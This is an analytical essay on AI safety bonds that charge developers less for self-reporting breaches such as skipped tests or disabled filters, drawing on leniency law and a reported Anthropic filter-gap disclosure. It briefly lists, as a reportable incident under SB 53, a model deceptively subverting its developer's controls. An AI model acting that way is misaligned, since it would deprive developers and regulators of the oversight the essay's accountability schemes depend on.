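*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studies how an authority that catches only some violators should treat those that come forward. It proposes charging violators that report themselves slightly less than they would pay on average if they stayed silent.

Suppose a developer has posted a $100 million bond and has a 30 percent chance of being caught if it hides a breach. Hiding the breach costs it $30 million on average, so it will report the breach if it forfeits only $29 million for doing so. If the chance of being caught is 60 percent, hiding the breach costs $60 million on average, and the developer will report it even if it forfeits $59 million.

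Cutting the forfeiture from $100 million to $29 million for developers that report their own breaches barely weakens deterrence. A developer that could make $25 million by skipping a test would still lose money overall. The cut would change the decision only for a developer that stood to gain between $29 million and $30 million. If 100 developers hid their breaches, the adjudicator would catch about 30 of them and collect $3 billion. If all 100 reported, it would collect $2.9 billion and know about every breach.

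Kaplow and Shavell found that this arrangement saves the authority the cost of detecting violators that report themselves, and gives those violators a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. Certainty matters most to a smaller company, which might pay more than $30 million to avoid a 30 percent chance of losing $100 million.

Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added that a firm that hides a violation cleans up only if the authority catches it. If ten developers hide a faulty safeguard and three are caught, seven faults could remain. Self-reporting's advantage in getting faults repaired is smaller if a developer can quietly switch a filter back on, and larger if the repair would attract attention, such as taking a model off the market to finish a test.

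The difficulty is that the drafters of a bond have to set the charge without knowing the chance of discovery.

| Chance of discovery | Average cost of silence | If reporting costs $29 million | If reporting costs $59 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20 million | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| 30% | $30 million | Reports | Stays silent |
| 60% | $60 million | Reports, but the breach costs it $31 million less than silence would | Reports |

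Random checks make this easier because both sides know the odds of detection. With the four checks a year in the earlier example, the chance of detecting a skipped test is at least 20 percent, and tips from insiders can only raise it.

The charge for a reported breach also has to account for the other costs of reporting. Suppose that news of the breach would lead to $20 million in lawsuits. Staying silent then has an expected cost of 30 percent of $120 million, or $36 million, while a developer that reports is certain to pay the $20 million. It will report only if the adjudicator charges less than $16 million.

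### Why a developer might avoid looking

A developer knows when it has deliberately skipped a test, but it may not know that a filter has been off for months. It has to search for such faults before it can report them.

*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes a costly review by the Coors Brewing Company, which found that spilled beer at its brewery in Golden, Colorado, was producing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1 million in fines for violations it would never have found by itself.

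Pfaff and Sanchirico argue that ordinary penalties make companies investigate too little, because an investigation leaves behind documents and informed employees, which make discovery more likely. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analyzed a similar problem with companies that monitor their employees for crimes.

Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to audit itself, and there is a 10 percent chance that a safeguard it promised has failed without anyone noticing. The adjudicator has a 30 percent chance of discovering such a failure, or 60 percent if the developer audits itself and leaves a paper trail.

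| What the developer does | Average loss, before the cost of the audit |
|---|---|
| Doesn't look | $3 million |
| Looks, and hides any failure | $6 million |
| Looks, and reports any failure for $59 million | $5.9 million |
| Looks, and reports any failure for $29 million | $2.9 million |

A $59 million charge would persuade a developer that had already found a failure to report it, but would also discourage other developers from looking. The charge for an accidental failure should therefore reflect the chance of discovery *before* the audit. It must also be low enough that the audit is still worth paying for, which means below $20 million if the audit costs $1 million.

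Pfaff and Sanchirico also propose ways to encourage audits without relying on confessions, such as charging less when the evidence comes from the company's own investigation. In figures adapted from their example, a regulator catches 30 percent of violators that investigate themselves, mostly through revealing documents, and 15 percent of those that don't, mostly by other means. For a violation that does $3 million of harm, it could charge $4 million if it found such a document and $24 million if it didn't. The average fine, counting violators that aren't caught, would then be $3 million whether or not a company investigated itself, so investigating would no longer increase it.

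They also propose an extra fine for a harm that the company would have fixed if it had looked. This suits AI safeguards, since a filter is easy to test and a developer that finds it switched off will usually switch it back on. A bond could require an extra forfeiture for any failure that a monthly test would have revealed.

### The race to confess

The most successful use of leniency has been against cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers. The US Department of Justice made its program much more generous in August 1993. The first company to report a cartel can escape criminal prosecution, as can its cooperating employees, sometimes even after an investigation has begun. The other members can at best negotiate guilty pleas. In the European Union, the first company to report can avoid a fine entirely. The next company to provide valuable evidence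 gets 30 to 50 percent off its fine, the one after that 20 to 30 percent, and any others up to 20 percent.

The reward for confessing first makes cartel members fear each other. Suppose a cartel is worth $50 million to each of two members, and each has a 30 percent chance of a $100 million fine. If both stay silent, each gains $20 million on average. If one confesses, both lose the profit, but only the other pays the fine. A member should therefore confess first if it sees more than about a 17 percent chance that its partner will confess, and its partner can make the same calculation.

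Researchers can't count undiscovered cartels, so Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked for an indirect sign that the American leniency program worked. If leniency made cartels easier to detect, discoveries should have jumped soon after the 1993 changes. If it also deterred companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later have fallen below their original level, because there would have been fewer cartels to find.

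Miller found this pattern in 20 years of federal cartel charges, from 1985 to 2005, and estimated that the rate of cartel formation fell by roughly 60 percent and the detection rate rose by about as much. The method can't completely separate the effect of leniency from that of other changes in the period, such as much larger fines. Steffen Brenner (2009), however, found no sign that the EU's first leniency program, introduced in 1996, made collusion harder, although the data ended in 2003, soon after the EU had strengthened the program.

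A developer that skips a test alone has no partner who might report it first. It has to worry only about auditors, insiders and outside testers, so leniency is less effective. With only the four random checks, the developer would report only if the charge was below $20 million. If confidential staff interviews raised the chance of discovery to about 53 percent, as in the earlier example, it would report even at a charge of $52 million.

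The bond can create some of the same pressure by giving the developer its discount only if it reports before anyone else. The developer then risks losing the discount to an earlier report from any employee who might claim a whistleblower reward. If an outside evaluator or supplier helped hide the breach, the terms can create a true race by offering leniency to whichever party comes forward first.

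American cartel law also reduces the damages that a company that confesses may owe in lawsuits by victims. Victims can normally sue each member of a cartel for three times the harm the whole cartel caused. Since 2004, a company that has been granted leniency and helps the victims' lawyers has owed only the actual harm from its own sales. A bond can't limit claims by people who didn't agree to it, so the discount for a developer that reports its own breach may have to be larger to make up for this.

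Leniency can backfire if confessions keep an authority so busy that it stops looking for other violations, because companies that stay silent are then less likely to be caught. An adjudicator should continue its random checks no matter how many developers report themselves.

### What has happened when lone companies confess?

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Justice both offer leniency to companies acting alone, so their policies are closer models than the cartel programs. The Justice Department policy in the table has applied across the department since March 2026, except to antitrust cases.

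| | EPA audit policy | Justice Department policy |
|---|---|---|
| When to report | Within 21 days of discovery, and before an outsider would have exposed the violation | Reasonably promptly, and before an investigation or an imminent threat of exposure |
| Repair | Normally within 60 days | Timely, with steps to prevent a recurrence |
| Reward | No punitive penalty, or 75% off if a systematic audit didn't find the violation | No prosecution if the company meets every condition, or as much as 75% off the fine if it narrowly misses |
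| Repeat violations | Generally excludes a similar violation at the same site within three years | A recent similar offense can count against the company |
| What the company still owes | Any significant profit from the violation | Its profit from the crime and compensation for victims |

The EPA's policy has attracted many reports. *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, a 2004 article by Pfaff and Sanchirico, compared the reported violations with those the EPA had found itself. The reported ones were typically minor and more likely to involve paperwork than emissions. Pfaff and Sanchirico had warned in 2000 that a company might confess to small harms to distract the regulator from serious ones. A more innocent explanation is that companies make more paperwork mistakes.

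Research by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel is more favorable. In 2008, they found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if the regulator had recently inspected them. In 2011, they found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these companies less. That was reasonable if the companies had improved, but a company with something to hide would also want fewer inspections.

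The evidence for the Justice Department's approach is weaker. The department began a trial version for foreign bribery cases in April 2016 and received 30 voluntary reports in the next 18 months, up from 18 in the previous 18. The numbers are small, and the department was hiring ten more bribery prosecutors at the time. Companies may have reported themselves because of the discount, the greater chance of discovery, or both.

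### When the government takes leniency back

An authority has to be able to revoke leniency from a company that lied to get it. But companies won't confess if they expect the authority to take their evidence and then break the deal.

The chemical tanker company Stolt-Nielsen signed a leniency agreement with the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in January 2003. The company stated in the agreement that it had taken "prompt and effective action" to leave a cartel after discovering it. Its cooperation helped the division obtain guilty pleas from two rivals, Odfjell and Jo Tankers, which paid fines totaling $62 million. But the division came to believe that Stolt-Nielsen had kept colluding for months after its general counsel learned of the cartel in early 2002, and it revoked the agreement in March 2004.

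Stolt-Nielsen persuaded a federal judge to block the prosecution, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2006, holding that the company could use the agreement as a defense only after it was indicted. The division indicted the company that September.

The government then had to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that Stolt-Nielsen had materially broken the agreement. After a hearing, a judge found that the government had not proved this and dismissed the indictment in November 2007. The judge concluded that Stolt-Nielsen had acted promptly, partly because it had adopted a new compliance policy and told its competitors about it.

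The division rewrote its model agreement the next year. Applicants now have to prove that they qualify, and they agree not to challenge a revocation in court until they are indicted.

Stolt-Nielsen had more protection than Boeing, whose agreement let the Justice Department declare a breach at its sole discretion. But Stolt-Nielsen still waited almost five years after signing its agreement to get the benefit. A developer might not report its own breach if it expected a similar fight over a $71 million discount.

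A bond's terms can make such disputes rarer by replacing words like "prompt" with deadlines. They can also divide the burden of proof between the developer and the claimant. The developer should have to prove that it reported on time and made the repair, because it can prove both with dated records. A claimant that wants to revoke the discount later should have to prove that the report contained a material falsehood or omission. The adjudicator, not the claimant, should decide whether to revoke the discount.

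### Reports that the law already requires

AI developers already have to report some incidents to governments. Kodama and Chen list the deadlines under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

| Rules | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorized access to model weights; a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls | 15 days after discovery |
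| SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

New York's law will shorten the usual deadline to 72 hours. Under SB 53, failing to report an incident can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

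Neither list includes a skipped test or a disabled filter unless it leads to one of these incidents, so most confessions to broken promises would be voluntary. When the law does require the confession, the case against a discount is that a company shouldn't be rewarded for obeying the law. The Justice Department takes this view and doesn't treat a disclosure as voluntary if the company already had a duty to disclose the misconduct to the department.

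That approach could work badly with a bond. Suppose a developer has posted a $100 million bond and breaks a promise, leading to an incident that SB 53 requires it to report. If it hides the incident and has a 30 percent chance of being caught, its expected loss is 30 percent of $101 million, or about $30 million. If it reports the incident and gets no discount, it loses the full $100 million. The bond would therefore make the developer less likely to report.

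The discount should therefore cover mandatory reports too, but the developer should have to do more than file the required report. SB 53 requires the report to give only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident counts as critical and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer can provide this without mentioning that it broke a promise. The EU Code goes further by requiring the root cause, the chain of events and the corrective measures, with a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. To earn the discount, a developer should give the adjudicator the same explanation, identify the promise it broke and hand over the records.

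Drafters who dislike rewarding legal compliance could describe the same payments as a $29 million forfeiture for the breach and another $71 million for hiding it. The developer's incentives would be the same, but the burden of proof might change. A developer would naturally have to show that it qualified for a discount, while a claimant would have to prove concealment to get the additional $71 million.

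### Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made one of the most detailed self-disclosures by an AI developer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters meant to stop its models from helping someone build a biological weapon did not cover contractors who rated or tested the models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

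A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging of suspicious requests, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts, using one of its models. The model marked 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and contractors testing the models' defenses had produced 378. Staff read the other 62, plus 30 chosen at random from the contractors' transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

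The sample of 30 leaves some doubt, because Anthropic thought a malicious person could probably have got a job testing the models' defenses. If 5 percent of those 378 transcripts had concealed real misuse, the sample would have had about an 80 percent chance of including at least one of them. Reading all 378 would have taken modest extra work.

In February, when the gap was still open, Anthropic had rated the risk from its models as very low. It has also since raised its rating for that period to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that other, similar problems exist.

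It is debatable how voluntary this was. Anthropic's own policy requires a risk report every three to six months, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first. But the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought that Anthropic had revealed a lot it didn't have to, and welcomed this on the assumption that the company wasn't leaving out the worst. Outsiders can't easily test that assumption. An AI model that Anthropic asked to review the draft objected that the company had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents.

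The gap broke a commitment only if Anthropic had promised to filter contractors' chats. If it had, and a bond had covered the promise, Anthropic's report would have met some of the usual conditions for leniency, because the company had closed the gap, investigated the consequences and explained the cause. Timing would have been a problem. If Anthropic closed the gap in April as soon as it discovered it, the public learned about it about four months after the discovery, well past the EPA's 21-day limit.

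The same report covered another failure that would have deserved less credit, because Anthropic did not find it itself. In April, the company learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had used a flaw to get unauthorized access to its models, including about two weeks of access to the powerful Mythos Preview without biological filters. It contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which is a good reason for a smaller penalty.

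The filter gap also shows why the charge for an accidental failure may have to be very low. With the logging off, an outsider was unlikely to notice the gap. If the chance was 5 percent, a developer with a $100 million bond would have lost $5 million on average by staying silent, so it would not have reported the gap if that meant a $29 million charge.

One developer's disclosure can also prompt others to search their own records. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, wrote to Anthropic about security incidents that the company had failed to detect for about three months. Anthropic reviewed its test runs two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. A developer that searches its records because of another's disclosure should still be eligible for leniency, because nobody has yet accused it of anything.

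### Terms for a reduced forfeiture

The deadline for reporting is the most important term of the discount. The discount should end when the adjudicator announces a check of the promise or a claimant files a complaint about it. Otherwise, a developer that skipped a test could wait for the adjudicator to announce its random checks and confess, for $29 million, only if the test was on the list. With a 20 percent chance of a check, waiting would cost $5.8 million on average, so the developer would never confess early. The developer should also have to report within 15 days of discovering the breach, the same period as under SB 53.

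The terms also have to define when a breach counts as discovered. If the reporting period began only when senior executives learned of the breach, their staff could avoid telling them. The EPA starts its 21 days when any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. A bond could apply the same rule to the staff who run the promised tests and safeguards.

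A developer that is too late for the main discount can still save the adjudicator time by cooperating, but the reward should be small. If the developer could halve its forfeiture after getting caught, the expected cost of silence would be 30 percent of $50 million, or $15 million, and the forfeiture for an early report would have to be even lower to make reporting worthwhile. A late discount of 10 percent would raise the expected cost of silence to $27 million.

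The developer's report should be complete enough that the adjudicator can check it without starting its own investigation. It should cover the promise, the model, the dates, the cause and who approved the release, with the records attached. The discount should apply only to the breaches in the report. A developer that confesses to losing a log, for example, should get no discount for a skipped test it didn't report. The adjudicator also shouldn't cut back its checks in return for a confession, since that would reward developers for confessing to something small.

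The developer should also repair the breach within a fixed period. For a skipped test, that means running the test on the released model and withdrawing the model if it fails. For a disabled filter, it means restoring the filter and reviewing what happened while it was off. Sixty days would be reasonable for a review, but the developer should restore a filter within hours if its absence is dangerous.

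The discount for self-reporting is harder to set for repeat breaches. If a developer gets the same discount every time, it can treat $29 million as the price of an early release. If it gets no discount the second time, it will hide the breach. The adjudicator can avoid both problems by checking the developer more often after its first breach. If that raises the chance of discovery from 30 to 60 percent, the charge for reporting a second breach can rise to $59 million and still be less than the expected cost of hiding it.

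The forfeit should also have a minimum, so that a developer can't profit from a deliberate breach by confessing to it. The EPA and the Justice Department both try to take back such profits. But if a developer made $40 million by skipping a test, a $40 million minimum would make reporting more expensive than silence, which costs $30 million on average. The minimum wouldn't prevent the breach, because a developer that skipped the test and stayed silent would still come out $10 million ahead on average.

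In that case the bond is too small. With a 30 percent chance of discovery, it would have to exceed $133 million for the expected loss from hiding the breach to exceed the $40 million the developer gained. If the bond stayed the same, the adjudicator would have to raise the chance of discovery above 40 percent. An accidental failure usually brings the developer little profit, so the minimum loss can be much lower, perhaps $1 million plus the cost of the repair. A developer that claims a failure was accidental should have to support the claim with records from the time, including records of when each manager learned of the failure.
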